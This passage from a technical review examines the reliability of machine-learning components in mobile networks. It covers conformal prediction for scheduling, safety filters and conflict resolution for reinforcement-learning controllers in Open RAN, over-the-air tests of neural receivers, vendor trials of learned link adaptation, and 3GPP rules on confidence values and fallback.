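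In the interference task, Su and colleagues found similar Brier scores for the conformal and uncorrected estimates, although only the conformal ones were reliable. This can happen because the Brier score changes little when small probabilities are wrong. For example, if 1% of sets miss, an estimate of 0.1% for every set has a Brier score of 0.00998, and an estimate of 2% has 0.01000. The first estimate scores slightly better even though it is ten times too low. Dividing the actual miss rate by that estimate gives 10, which makes the underestimate obvious.

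All these simulations drew their calibration and test cases from the same pool, so they confirm the guarantees only when conditions do not change. In the comparison below, $n$ is the number of calibration cases.

| Method | Data needed | Running cost | Guarantee | Under distribution shift | Use for a controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian learning or an ensemble | Training data only | One run per sample, for example 5 or 30 | Calibration only for exact Bayesian learning with the right model family | Disagreement may rise, but need not | Request more pilots or fall back when models disagree |
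| Temperature scaling | Held-out cases | One division | None | Keeps correcting for the old conditions | Compare the corrected probability with a threshold |
| Split conformal prediction | At least 9 held-out cases for 90% coverage | One run and a comparison for each possible answer | Average coverage | Guarantee lost without warning | Choose an action that suits every answer in the set |
| Cross-validation conformal prediction | The same cases for training and calibration | Several networks to train and run | Miss rate below roughly twice the target | Guarantee lost without warning | The same, usually with smaller sets |
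| Online conformal prediction | The true answer after each prediction | One run and a small update | Long-run coverage | Recovers after a period of extra misses | Keep a reserve that grows after misses |
| Backward conformal prediction | Held-out cases; cannot report less than $1/(n+1)$ | One run and a short formula | Average ratio at most 1 | Guarantee lost without warning | Use a set of fixed cost, or fall back if its estimated risk is too high |
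| PAC conformal prediction | Held-out cases, with a margin that shrinks as $n$ grows | One run and a stored threshold | Estimate high enough for a chosen share of calibration sets | Guarantee lost without warning | Decide whether an average budget is large enough |

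## Experiments on learned scheduling and network control

A scheduler that relies on a wrong traffic forecast either fails to deliver urgent packets on time or wastes capacity. Cohen and colleagues measured both effects in their 2023 study of scheduling for ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC). They set exactly how wrong the forecast was, which makes the study a clear controlled test of how forecast errors lead to bad scheduling decisions.

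### Reserving slots for urgent packets

In the simulation, a base station divides each frame into 12 slots. Before a frame starts, the station reserves some slots for urgent packets and leaves the rest to ordinary broadband users. Each urgent packet needs its own reserved slot, either the one in which it arrives or the next. The frame succeeds only if every urgent packet gets one.

Each frame contains between zero and six urgent packets. From one frame to the next, the traffic gains a packet with probability 16%, loses one with probability 16%, and otherwise stays the same. The predictor uses this model with the wrong probability, either 2% or 40% instead of 16%. Its average forecast is therefore about right, and almost all of its error is in how much uncertainty it assigns to the next frame.

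The conventional scheduler adds traffic patterns, starting with the most likely, until their predicted probabilities total the 90% target, then reserves enough slots for all of them. With the 2% predictor, an exact repeat already has a probability of 96%, so the scheduler reserves slots only for that pattern. The frame fails whenever the traffic gains a packet, which explains most of the measured failures that left reliability at 82%. With the 40% predictor, the scheduler prepared for many unlikely patterns. It reached 98% reliability but left only 45% of the slots to broadband users.

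Cohen and colleagues' own scheduler uses an online conformal update to adjust its working miss rate after every frame. It met the 90% target with both predictors. With the 40% predictor, the share of slots for broadband users rose from 45% to 66%. A scheduler with perfect foresight would leave them about 75% of slots, because the traffic averages three urgent packets per frame.

The online guarantee needs an option that cannot fail, which here is reserving all 12 slots. This relies on the simplifying assumptions that at most one new urgent packet arrives per slot and that a packet sent in a reserved slot always gets through. On a real link, fading could destroy that packet. The update also requires devices to tell the base station when a packet did not get a slot in time.

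The strictest test had a 99% target and ran for 4,000 frames with many combinations of true and assumed probabilities. The conventional scheduler missed the target or reserved too much, depending on how the two differed, while the corrected one stayed near 99%. A 1% failure rate is a thousand times the general URLLC target of one in 100,000, and 4,000 frames are far too few to test for that target.

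### How errors spread in reinforcement learning

The scheduler's decisions did not affect the urgent traffic, but many learned controllers change the network they measure. Designers often train these controllers with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions and learns which ones bring the most reward over time. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* (Lu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the uses of this method in Open RAN. An agent may divide capacity among slices, decide when to hand a phone over to another cell, set transmit power, or put a quiet cell to sleep to save energy. Control applications called xApps make such decisions in less than a second, while slower ones called rApps set longer-term policy.

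Many agents store a value $Q(s,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the training algorithm moves this estimate towards

$$r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the new state, and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. The maximum favours overrated actions. If five actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 1.16. With $\gamma=0.9$, the previous estimate becomes about 1.05 too high. If the same error enters at every step, the excess can build up to ten times that. Estimates tend to be worst for actions the agent has rarely tried, so overconfidence can steer it towards the actions it has the least evidence for.

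Actions also determine which data the agent collects. If a slicing agent wrongly learns that a factory's robots need half of the network's capacity, it stops trying smaller shares and never gets the data that would correct the mistake. If it underestimates the robots' needs, it does get corrective data, but only by delaying their messages. Calibration also suffers, because data from one control policy are generally not exchangeable with data from another.

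When several applications control a network, each one operates under conditions that the others change. Lu and colleagues point out that independently developed applications can make the network non-stationary. For example, if an energy-saving application starts lowering transmit power more often, a handover agent's past data no longer describe how signal strength changes, even though the users and buildings are the same.

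### Hard limits and action filters

Operators have limits, such as a maximum latency, that should hold regardless of the savings from exceeding them. If latency is just one term in the reward, the agent can exceed the limit when the savings are large enough. For example, if bandwidth savings and a latency score each have a weight of 0.5, saving 40% of the bandwidth adds 0.20 to the reward, while a drop of 0.3 in the latency score subtracts 0.15. The total reward still rises, so the agent favors saving bandwidth despite the worse latency.

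An action filter instead checks each action before it takes effect and replaces any that would break a limit. *SafeSlice* (Nagib, Abou-Zeid and Hassanein, 2025) simulated one for a base station with three slices: video, voice and virtual-reality gaming. The gaming traffic came from real recordings. Every 100 ms, an agent chooses how much bandwidth each slice gets, and a separate model predicts the resulting latency. If the predicted latency exceeds the limit, the filter substitutes the closest action that the model predicts to be safe.

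Nagib and colleagues compared the filtered agent with the same type of agent without a filter, whose reward included latency, and with a common method that learns how heavily to weigh the latency constraint. They tested all four combinations in which the traffic and the latency limit either matched training or differed from it. The unfiltered agent broke the long-term latency limit in all four. The other baseline kept violations low only when conditions resembled training. The filter reduced violations by up to 93% relative to the baselines, although the unfiltered agent used the least bandwidth.

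The filter did relatively worse when the gaming limit dropped from 10 ms to 5 ms. Nagib and colleagues suggest that prediction errors matter more at a lower limit. The latency model had a root-mean-square error of 4.42 on a scale from 0 to 50 ms, and the filter compared its prediction with the limit without a safety margin. If the errors were Gaussian with the same spread at every latency, a 95% margin would be 7.3 ms. The filter could then accept only actions with a predicted latency below 2.7 ms under the 10 ms limit, and none under the 5 ms limit. Errors at low latencies are probably smaller, since Nagib and colleagues report that a perfect predictor performed only slightly differently.

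Filters also tend to select actions whose latency the model has underestimated. The closest action that passes often has a predicted latency just under the limit, and if errors are symmetric, about half of such actions will exceed it. The published algorithm also does not specify what to do when no action passes. Delay is another problem. By the time an action takes effect, the network may no longer be in the state that the controller measured, as Barker, Ebrahimi Dorcheh and colleagues (2026) describe for learned control in general in *AI-Native Open RAN*.

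*SlicePlanner* (2026) adds a second check after the action has taken effect and can roll the change back. This can catch errors in the filter's model, but only after the action has affected users. A simple fallback is not always safe either. In the paper's single-cell simulation, a fixed division of capacity had the most latency violations of any method, at up to 38.2%.

### Conflicts between control applications

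Actions that are safe on their own can be harmful when combined. In a direct conflict, two applications set the same parameter to different values. In an indirect conflict, they change different parameters that affect the same performance measure. An implicit conflict arises from a less obvious dependency that may appear only during operation. Two simulation studies from 2026 examined the same direct conflict, in which one application raises a cell's transmit power to improve coverage while another lowers it to save energy.

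Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN*, used conformal prediction to decide whether to intervene. Their simple model predicts that the weakest signal in the cell will change by the same number of decibels as the transmit power. From 180 past prediction errors, they calculated that an interval of ±3.36 dB should contain the true value 95% of the time. The controller then compares this interval with the operator's minimum of −95 dBm:

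- If the whole interval is at or above the minimum, it applies both requests.
- If the whole interval is below, it blocks or reduces the power cut.
- If the interval includes the minimum, it holds the power cut back and waits for new measurements, for at most two cycles of half a second. After that, it allows only as much of the cut as the lower end of the interval permits.

If the two requests cancel out, for example, the controller applies both requests if the current signal is at least −91.64 dBm and intervenes if it is below −98.36 dBm. Wadud and colleagues simulated 13 base stations and 117 users in 20 random runs, separate from those used for calibration.

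| Policy | Throughput | Energy used | Decisions with the signal below the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply every request | 68.4 Mbit/s | 4,513 J | 92.8% |
| Always favour coverage | 76.8 Mbit/s | 4,426 J | 78.5% |
| Conformal rule | 80.2 Mbit/s | 4,396 J | 58.2% |

Wadud and colleagues report that the conformal rule intervened 30% less often than fixed priority. In one run with 400 conflicts, fixed priority intervened in all of them and the conformal rule in 280. The conformal rule held back the power cut in another 101 conflicts while it waited. Counting these, it changed what the applications had requested in 381 conflicts, less than 5% fewer than fixed priority.

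The statistical guarantee, that the prediction error will exceed 3.36 dB in at most 5% of conflicts, adds little here. The rule applied both requests in only 4.8% of conflicts, so the signal could have fallen below the minimum every time without violating the guarantee. It is more reassuring that the signal never fell below the minimum in these cases in the simulation. The intervals covered 94.7% of the test values, but Wadud and colleagues measured this in runs without intervention, so it does not show that the intervals remain valid once the rule starts changing the network.

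It is also unclear why the rule reduced violations so much. In any given situation, it allows at least as much of the power cut as fixed priority does, so it cannot directly produce a stronger signal. The improvement must come from how the network changes over several cycles, which Wadud and colleagues do not analyse.

With a less accurate predictor, the rule would lead to fewer immediate decisions. When Wadud and colleagues widened the interval from ±3.36 to ±12 dB and reclassified the same conflicts, the share that led to an immediate decision fell from 88.5% to 14%.

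### When the network model is wrong

The other study deals with a controller whose model of the network has become inaccurate. Almohammedi, Balfaqih and colleagues (2026), in *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, use a digital twin, a simulation of the live network, to compare 21 compromises between the two power requests. The controller applies the one with the highest predicted utility, defined as throughput minus a weighted cost for power. It then measures the utility $U_t$ in the live network and updates a running average of the prediction error:

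$$\varepsilon_t=0.7\,\varepsilon_{t-1}+0.3\,\big|\hat U_t-U_t\big|$$

Once this average reaches 1, the controller stops following the twin and returns to the action that has achieved the best utility so far in the live network. If the twin becomes accurate again, the average falls and the controller resumes following the twin. If the average starts at zero, a constant error of 2 triggers the switch after two steps, an error of 1.1 triggers it after seven, and an error of 0.9 never triggers it.

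Almohammedi and colleagues simulated seven cells and made the twin overestimate neighbouring cells' transmit power by up to 10 dB. They measured regret, the shortfall in utility from the best achievable. With the largest error, a controller that always relied on the twin had an average regret of 11.19, while the switching controller had 0.55.

This test favours the fallback. The controller had ten steps with an accurate twin to find a good action, and afterwards only the twin changed. The live network's neighbouring cells kept the same power, so the stored action remained good. In practice, a twin often becomes inaccurate because the network itself has changed, which may also make the stored action outdated. Almohammedi and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the optimum changes slowly.

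The controller can also measure the twin's error only for actions it applies. If the twin accurately predicts the performance of the chosen power level but underestimates the performance of a better one, the running average of the error stays low and the controller never finds the better level.

### Detecting drift and deciding when to retrain

An agent can become unreliable even when it uses no separate model of the network. In *Uncertainty-aware zero-touch drift management for trustworthy DRL in 5G/6G networks*, Ameur, Brik and Ksentini (2026) designed a detector for drift, their term for a decline in an agent's performance after deployment. When the detector finds drift, it hands control to a rule-based policy and starts retraining. It gives equal weight to three signals: changes in network performance, in the agent's situations and actions, and in the agent's epistemic uncertainty.

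They estimate this uncertainty with evidential learning, which needs only one run of one network. For a choice among $K$ actions, the network outputs an amount of evidence $\alpha_i$ for each action. The probability of action $i$ is $\alpha_i$ divided by the total evidence, and the uncertainty is $K$ divided by the same total. Evidence of 16, 2 and 2 gives probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10% and an uncertainty of 0.15. Evidence of 160, 20 and 20 gives the same probabilities but an uncertainty of 0.015.

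The slicing test by Ameur and colleagues has continuous actions and so needs a different formula. They give the expected variance of the noise, which normally measures aleatoric uncertainty. To measure epistemic uncertainty, the formula would divide this variance by another network output that reflects the amount of evidence. If they implemented the formula as printed, the uncertainty signal could rise because traffic became noisier, not only because it became unfamiliar.

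Ameur and colleagues tested three types of agent that divided capacity among three simulated network slices. The simulation included a sudden and lasting change in conditions. They compared their detector with three existing methods.

| Signal used to detect drift | Accuracy | Share of alarms that were right | Share of drift detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined index with uncertainty | 91% | 89% | 93% |
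| Errors of a learned model of the network | 81% | 76% | 83% |
| Errors in predicting the agent's actions | 72% | 79% | 63% |
| Falling reward | 70% | 57% | 87% |

The combined index was best on every measure, but Ameur and colleagues do not report its accuracy without the uncertainty signal, so the gain may come mostly from the other two signals. The results also depend on how common drift is. The three percentages for the combined index imply that drift made up about half of the test data and that the detector flagged about 11% of the normal data. If a real network drifted only 1% of the time, only about one in 13 of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Each false alarm would replace a working agent with simple rules and start an unnecessary retraining. Ameur and colleagues tested neither the rule-based policy nor the retraining, so it is unknown how much service either would save.

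Retraining a traffic forecaster uses computing power, so an operator may prefer to tolerate a small loss of accuracy. In *ADORN*, Subudhi, Chirumamilla and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to decide whether to retrain the forecaster. The agent uses the mean and variance of recent traffic but no uncertainty estimate, and its reward depends on whether the forecast error exceeds 25%. The traffic came from Colosseum, a large radio emulator, and each training episode contained eight decisions.

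| Policy | Retrainings per episode | Forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| Always retrain | 8 | 15–16% |
| Retrain at random | About 4 | 18–19% |
| Learned policy | 1–3 | 17–18% |

The learned policy saves computation, but the comparison omits the obvious baseline, a rule that retrains whenever the error exceeds 25%. Even with random retraining, the error ended well below this limit, so such a rule might also have retrained rarely. Subudhi and colleagues tested only the forecasts and did not use them to allocate capacity.

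### How common these safeguards are

Safeguards of this kind still appear uncommon, judging by the 2026 surveys. Barker and colleagues cite dozens of learned controllers for Open RAN. Among those built to keep working when conditions change, they name three that also try to stay within operating limits, including SafeSlice and a slicing method by Tuerxun and Nakao that learns a model of the network. They name one that uses Bayesian uncertainty to choose actions. They recommend, as a requirement for future systems, that controllers detect when conditions differ from those they were validated for and then limit their own actions or switch to a tested fallback.

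Lu and colleagues compare ten groups of earlier surveys and rate coverage of trustworthy AI as low in seven. Almohammedi and colleagues compare their method with ten earlier works or groups of works on conflicts and digital twins. By their criteria, none returns to an action proven in the live network when its model becomes inaccurate, but they chose criteria that match their own design. They also mention one earlier system that checks actions against safety constraints and can return to a verified configuration.

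None of the experiments above controlled a physical radio network. ADORN came closest by using traffic recorded from an emulator, but it processed that traffic offline. Barker and colleagues cite slicing agents that run on experimental networks with open-source 5G software, so the control loop works outside simulation. *Experimental Classification of xApp Conflicts in O-RAN* (2026) lists earlier studies of conflicts between applications on testbeds with real phones. One used a single phone, and a later one used three phones over the air with two applications changing the same slice's capacity.

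## Evidence from over-the-air tests and live networks

Neural receivers are easier to test on real signals than network controllers are. Engineers can record a received signal once and run any number of receivers on the recording, whereas a controller's decisions change what the network does next. The receiver tests are therefore more informative, although most come from small testbeds. In live networks, the best-documented learned feature chooses data rates, and nearly all the figures about it come from the companies that sell or use it.

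### Simulation-trained receivers on real signals

An early test at Nokia showed how much the choice of channel model for training matters. Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (*Adapting to Reality*, 2024) trained copies of DeepRx on different 3GPP channel models and ran them on signals recorded inside a steel-roofed building. Some copies trained on a single model barely beat random guessing. Two of the poor performers had seemed to converge normally in training. A copy trained on a random mixture of models did as well as the best of the others.

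Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in *Design and Over-the-Air Evaluation of a Digital Twin-Driven...*, a newer test with two single-antenna software radios in a corridor. They compared a conventional receiver with two neural ones, one trained on 3GPP channels and the other on 28,671 channels that a ray tracer computed from a 3D model of the corridor.

| Position of the transmitter | Conventional | Neural, 3GPP channels | Neural, corridor model |
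|---|---|---|---|
| 1, in direct view | 15.5 Mbit/s | 9.5 Mbit/s | 23.9 Mbit/s |
| 4, around a corner | 4.1 Mbit/s | 2.4 Mbit/s | 16.2 Mbit/s |
| 5, also out of view | 3.4 Mbit/s | 0 Mbit/s | 3.7 Mbit/s |

All three receivers used the same modulation and code rate, so a lower data rate mainly reflects more failed blocks. The corridor-trained receiver also had the highest data rate at the other two positions. The training channels may not fully explain the gap between the two neural receivers, because Chen and colleagues trained their own network in three stages with an extra loss term and describe the other only as the original 3GPP-trained version. They report only one mean rate per position, without the number of runs or the spread across them.

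Training in simulation reduced performance much less in a later Nokia study. In *Cross-Site Transfer and Spatial Forgetting in OTA-Trained Neural Receivers* (2026), Luostari, Korpi and colleagues measured signals at eight sites and chose an industrial area with steel halls as the difficult case. The table shows how much less signal each version needed than a simple conventional receiver to get 99% of the bits right before decoding.

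| Training data | Gain at the industrial site | Gain at the other seven sites |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 2.32 dB | 2.08 dB |
| Seven other sites | 2.44 dB | 2.58 dB |
| All eight sites together | 2.73 dB | 2.57 dB |
| Seven other sites, then fine-tuning at the industrial site | 2.91 dB | 2.47 dB |

Here even the simulation-trained receiver clearly beat the conventional one. Both studies used simple conventional receivers, so the strength of the baseline probably doesn't explain the disagreement. More likely, the 3GPP-trained network was a poor match for the corridor, like some of the single-model copies of DeepRx. Fine-tuning at one site worsened performance at the others by about 0.1 dB, which matters if an operator wants to use one set of weights everywhere.

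In *Sim2Field*, Ford, Madadi and colleagues (2025) replaced only the channel estimator with a learned one and kept the conventional equalizer and decoder. Their system at Samsung ran in real time with a commercial phone 15 m from the base station, without line of sight. People walking through the laboratory kept changing the channel, so the team ran the learned and conventional estimators in parallel on the same received samples. The learned estimator achieved up to 40% higher throughput. In a separate comparison, an estimator trained on 3GPP channels reached 19 Mbit/s with a block error rate (BLER) of 18%, and one trained on a model of the laboratory reached 22 Mbit/s with a BLER of 16%. Both error rates were well above the link's 10% target. Tests with a channel emulator suggest that the advantage is limited to weak signals, since it peaked at 41% near −1 dB and mostly disappeared above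 2 to 3 dB.

The gap between simulation and reality can also make a receiver too cautious. *RemoteRF* (2026) describes a receiver trained on simulated bursts of interference and tested against a real interfering transmitter. The receiver learned to ignore the affected symbols and rely on the parity bits. This works when interference hits a few symbols of a codeword, but the receiver stops improving when interference hits too many.

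### Training on measured signals

Training a neural receiver on a block that failed to decode requires knowing which bits the phone sent. Baytekin, Wiesmayr and colleagues (2026), in *Site-Specific Finetuning of Neural Receivers with Real-World 5G NR Measurements*, recovered these bits by re-encoding the contents of the later retransmission that succeeded. Their 5G testbed in Zurich recorded transmissions from commercial phones in a laboratory, on an office floor and on a drone flying at up to 15 m/s.

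In the laboratory, fine-tuning on 7,500 recorded slots cut the block error rate (BLER) of a simulation-trained receiver by more than half. The improvement held when the training signals came from a Samsung phone and the test signals from an iPhone. A small version of the fine-tuned network roughly matched an advanced conventional receiver and took 0.7 ms to run. A larger version performed better but took 2.2 ms, more than twice the latency budget of ultra-reliable low-latency communication (URLLC).

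Baytekin and colleagues' test set may slightly favour the neural receivers over the conventional one. It contains 100 slots that the conventional receiver lost and 900 that it decoded, a loss rate of 10%, whereas that receiver lost between 5% and 10% of slots during the measurements. Suppose both receivers really lose 5% of slots, and the neural one loses 60% of those that the conventional one loses. On the test set, the conventional receiver would lose 10% and the neural one only 7.9%, even though their true loss rates are equal. The comparison between the neural receiver before and after fine-tuning is less exposed to this problem.

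In *On the Impact of Site-Specific Training for a Real-World 5G NR System*, the same group (Wiesmayr, Baytekin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurements more than six months later. A receiver fine-tuned on either set of recordings still beat the simulation-trained one on the other set, but did less well than a receiver fine-tuned on recordings from the same period as the test data.

Their lowest error rate, about 6% of blocks lost, came from a conventional receiver that used measured channel statistics for channel estimation and passed information back and forth between its detector and decoder. In one setting, a simpler conventional receiver lost 72 percentage points more blocks with statistics from simulated channels than with measured ones. Distribution shift can therefore severely degrade even a receiver with no neural network if its settings come from a simulator.

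Measured training data can also reduce performance. In *Input-Correlated Supervision Noise Limits the Benefits of OTA Training for Learned Receivers*, Luostari, Korpi and colleagues (2026) gradually replaced simulated training data with measurements. A network that outputs log-likelihood ratios (LLRs) improved steadily, by up to about 0.9 dB. A learned channel estimator did best with a mixture, and at high signal strength it did worse with measurements alone than with simulation alone.

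The difference comes from the training labels. The true channel is unknown outdoors, so the team calculated the labels from the same noisy signal that the network takes as input. The network therefore learns to reproduce some of the noise. In a controlled simulation, such labels raised the estimation error by 1.8 to 2.7 dB, while label noise of equal power that was independent of the input raised it by at most 0.5 dB. More measurements cannot remove this bias. The network that outputs LLRs avoids it because it trains on decoded bits confirmed by a checksum.

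Luostari and colleagues discarded every slot that failed the checksum, which limits the data's use for reliability research. These slots were fewer than 1% of the total, but URLLC traffic tolerates far fewer losses than that, so they could include most of the cases that matter for it.

None of these receiver tests reports calibration, and a receiver can have a good BLER without being calibrated. The neural receivers in the study by Wiesmayr and colleagues pass their LLRs to a normalized min-sum decoder, which is largely insensitive to the overall scale of the LLRs, so a receiver with a temperature of 2 could have the same BLER as a calibrated one. Measuring the temperature would take little extra work, because the team knows the transmitted bits and has published its recordings and fine-tuning code.

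### Learned link adaptation in live networks

Several operators have tested versions of one Ericsson product, which replaces the rules for choosing a data rate with a model that responds to radio conditions in real time. In March, Ericsson (2026) announced a trial with the Australian operator Optus and said the model uses reinforcement learning. AT&T (2026) reported a demonstration on Intel processors the same month. In May, Ericsson (2026) reported results from T-Mobile in the United States, and in August, SoftBank (2026) published figures from Japan.

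| Operator | Setting | Gain in throughput | Gain in data per unit of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optus | One site on its 5G network | Over 20% in medium to poor radio conditions | No figure |
| AT&T | Demonstration of its planned cloud-based network | Up to 20% | No figure |
| T-Mobile | Large trials with live customer traffic | Up to 15% | Close to 10% |
| SoftBank | Commercial 5G network | Up to about 50%, average about 10% | Up to about 25%, average about 10% |

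AT&T and T-Mobile compared the model with older rule-based methods, and SoftBank compared it with "conventional technology". Optus and Ericsson contrasted it with static rules but did not describe the baseline further. The companies produced these figures themselves, and all four results come from the same product, so they are not independent evidence that learned link adaptation works in general.

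Details of the tests are scarce. Telecompetitor's *Ericsson Holds Successful Test of AI-Native Link Adaptation* noted that Ericsson gave no details when it announced an earlier field test with Bell Canada. The T-Mobile trial was broader. According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*, it began in the second quarter of 2025 and spread to several markets, including Los Angeles, New York and Salt Lake City. Ericsson says the results matched those of earlier, smaller tests, but does not give the number of cells or users.

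Other claims are harder to compare. *AI in the RAN moves toward the scale test* (Tomás, 2026) reports that AT&T and Verizon have seen improvements in throughput, spectral efficiency and coverage. Nokia claims a spectral efficiency gain of more than 20% and expects 50% by 2027, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Ericsson’s Modest 5G Traffic Forecast Miss*. In a study that Nokia commissioned, the 50% gain is a best case that requires conditions such as a heavily loaded cell with many antennas and many users in different directions.

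DeepSig, which develops neural receivers, reports field tests of them in commercial-style equipment for large cells, carried out with the Vietnamese operator Viettel and others. It says uplink throughput at the cell edge rose to two or three times that of a conventional receiver "in some cases", but it does not give a typical gain or a failure rate.

### Average gains and lost blocks

A maximum gain is a poor guide to results at other locations, as SoftBank's averages show. If one of five locations gained 50% and the average gain was 10%, the other four would have gained nothing on average, and some could have become slower. With 20 locations, the other 19 would still have gained about 8% on average. SoftBank does not give the number of locations or the result at the worst one.

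Throughput can also rise while reliability falls. Suppose a link using the old rules sends data at a rate of 100 and loses 10% of blocks, so it delivers 90. If a model raises the rate to 125 and the link loses 20% of blocks, it delivers 100. Throughput rises by 11%, but the share of blocks that need retransmission doubles. That might be acceptable for a video download but not for a machine that needs each message within a millisecond. Without the block error rate, a reader cannot tell whether the gains in the trials came from better predictions or from accepting more failures.

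Outer-loop link adaptation, which lowers the rate after failures, would limit such behaviour. Neither Ericsson nor SoftBank says whether this adaptation still corrects the model's choices in these trials.

Comparing two methods fairly is also harder on a live network than in a receiver test. Ford and colleagues could run both channel estimators on the same received samples, but a base station can send each block at only one rate. An operator could switch between the methods at random, say every few minutes, so that both run under similar traffic and weather. T-Mobile, Optus and SoftBank do not describe in their announcements how they made their comparisons.

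### Failure rates, worst locations and uncertainty

| Report | Failure rate on real signals | Results at difficult locations | Spread or interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | No, only data rates | Yes | No |
| Luostari and colleagues, eight sites | Bit errors before decoding | One site chosen in advance | Standard deviation over five training runs |
| Baytekin and colleagues | BLER | Separate results for each setting | No |
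| Wiesmayr and colleagues | BLER | Separate results for some settings | No |
| Ford and colleagues | BLER | One position in a laboratory | No |
| Ericsson, with T-Mobile | No | No | No |
| Ericsson, with Optus | No | One overall gain for medium to poor radio conditions | No |
| SoftBank | No | No | No |

None of these reports includes calibration results or a count of how often engineers had to return to a conventional method. SoftBank says it evaluated robustness and stability but publishes no numbers for either. The only measure of spread in the table covers differences between training runs, which were at most 0.05 dB. The gain would probably vary more from one new site to another, but the table does not measure this.

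### Service failures

The T-Mobile, Optus and SoftBank announcements mention no outage to which the learned feature contributed. This is weak evidence of safety, because companies write such announcements to present successes, and operators seldom publish enough detail about an outage to identify one software component as the cause.

Small failures would be especially hard to see from outside. The IEEE ComSoc blog cites an Ericsson estimate that about 60,000 network nodes now run AI features. If each node had one serious fault every ten years, there would be about 16 faults a day, but customers would experience most of them as temporary poor reception in one place.

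Conventional safeguards also hide errors. Because of checksums and retransmissions, customers notice a model's bad choice of rate only as slower service. A lack of visible failures therefore reflects both the model and its safeguards. The traffic is also mostly ordinary, such as the streaming, games and video calls that Ericsson highlights at T-Mobile, and can usually wait for a retransmission.

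## Uncertainty in mobile standards and safety-critical communications

Operators rarely publish failure rates, but mobile standards already require network equipment to exchange some information about how far to trust a prediction. 3GPP covers this in technical specifications (TS), which bind every supplier that claims to comply with them, and in technical reports (TR), which record studies and are non-binding. A specification sets out what equipment must do, but tests are needed to show whether it does so well, and there are far fewer tests than rules.

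### Confidence values in network analytics

The core network, which connects base stations to each other and to the internet, can include a Network Data Analytics Function. According to 3GPP's Release 18 *Network Data Analytics Functional Description*, this function produces statistics about past events or predictions of future ones. One part of it trains models and another runs them, and an operator can install the two separately. 3GPP's *Nnwdaf Services Description* lists recipients including the operator's management system, outside applications, and the network functions that manage mobility, sessions, slices and policy. They can request predictions of slice load, congestion or user movements, for example.

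The part that runs the model gives each prediction a confidence, which the 5G interface carries as a whole number from 0 to 100. 3GPP defines the field as the confidence of the prediction and leaves the calculation to the supplier. It does not specify a calibration method or a test of whether predictions with a confidence of 80 come true 80% of the time. How the policy function uses the analytics is also outside the scope of 3GPP's *Nnwdaf_AnalyticsInfo Service*.

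Suppose an operator reserves extra capacity whenever the analytics predict an overload with a confidence of at least 80. With one supplier's software, these predictions come true 80% of the time. The operator then switches to another supplier, whose predictions with the same confidence come true 50% of the time. The share of wasted reservations rises from a fifth to a half, but the confidence values look the same.

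A recipient can also request the accuracy of past analytics, which the analytics function calculates by comparing earlier predictions with what then happened. A 3GPP change request for Release 18 added this request and its response to the interface. 3GPP's *TS 23.288 V19.1.0* (2024) has a separate clause on accuracy monitoring, and *TS 29.552 V19.3.0* (2025) has one procedure for the accuracy of the analytics and another for the accuracy of the models behind them.

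However, a 2024 discussion paper at 3GPP pointed out that Release 18 defined only one model metric, accuracy. An accuracy report would not distinguish between the three receivers in the earlier calibration example. An operator could check calibration with little extra work, because accuracy monitoring already needs the pairs of predictions and outcomes, and the operator would only have to sort them by stated confidence.

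A harder problem is that acting on a warning can distort both measurements. If the network moves users out of a cell because of predicted congestion, the move may prevent the congestion, and a useful warning then counts as wrong. Operators can avoid this by ignoring a small random share of the warnings, where the harm would be small, and measuring accuracy and calibration only on those.

### Monitoring and fallback at the air interface

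3GPP began its *Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) for NR air interface* (2022), known as TR 38.843, for models that deal with the radio signal between phone and base station. The study covers a model's whole life cycle, including training, deployment and monitoring. Once a model is in service, the network can deactivate it, switch to another or fall back to a conventional method. *AI/ML Life Cycle Management for Interoperable AI Native RAN* (2025) traces part of this approach to Release 17, in which 3GPP specified monitoring and alarms for models across the network.

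3GPP's change request *Introduction of AI/ML for NR Air interface feature in TS38.300* (September 2025) added AI/ML for the air interface to the general specification of 5G radio. In the Release 19 version, 3GPP lists three uses: beam management, channel prediction and positioning.

If a model runs in the base station, 3GPP makes the base station responsible for monitoring it, and the base station does not notify the phone of any decision about the model. If the model runs in the phone, the base station still starts the monitoring and controls what happens to the model. One company's base station can therefore switch off a model that another company built and knows much better.

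All three uses have a conventional method to fall back on. A base station can measure every beam again, use the latest measured channel, or calculate a position from signal timing. The difficult part is deciding when to fall back, which depends on thresholds that the supplier or operator must choose. For example, if a beam predictor normally finds the best beam 90% of the time, the network might fall back when this drops to 70%.

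| Rule for fallback | Needless fallback at 90% | Correct fallback at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 misses in 10 checks | 7% | 62% |
| At least 10 misses in 50 checks | 2.5% | 96% |

The longer test is better on both counts but takes five times as long, and each check requires beam measurements that the predictor was meant to make unnecessary. The figures also assume that the checks are independent, and 50 checks provide much less information if the phone stays behind the same building throughout.

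Neural receivers are not among the three uses. 3GPP specifies the transmitted signal and a receiver's minimum performance, but not its internal design. A supplier can therefore install a neural receiver with or without the kind of fallback detector that Elnashar simulated. The monitoring rules for beam prediction don't apply to neural receivers.

*AI/ML in 3GPP 5G Advanced* (Taksande, Kiran and colleagues, December 2025) described Release 19 as nearly finished and Release 20 as just beginning. Release 20 contains the first technical studies for 6G radio, so its conclusions on AI are input for later specifications and do not yet require anyone to monitor a 6G model. AI terminology is also unsettled, and a draft of 3GPP's *TR 22.850* (2025) analyses whether the organisation's working groups use it consistently.

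### Positioning integrity

3GPP has gone much further with uncertainty in positioning. 3GPP's *Definitions, symbols and abbreviations* defines positioning integrity as a measure of trust in the accuracy of position data, together with the ability to raise an alert. The idea comes from aviation, where pilots need to know within seconds when satellite navigation is no longer good enough for landing. It uses four quantities:

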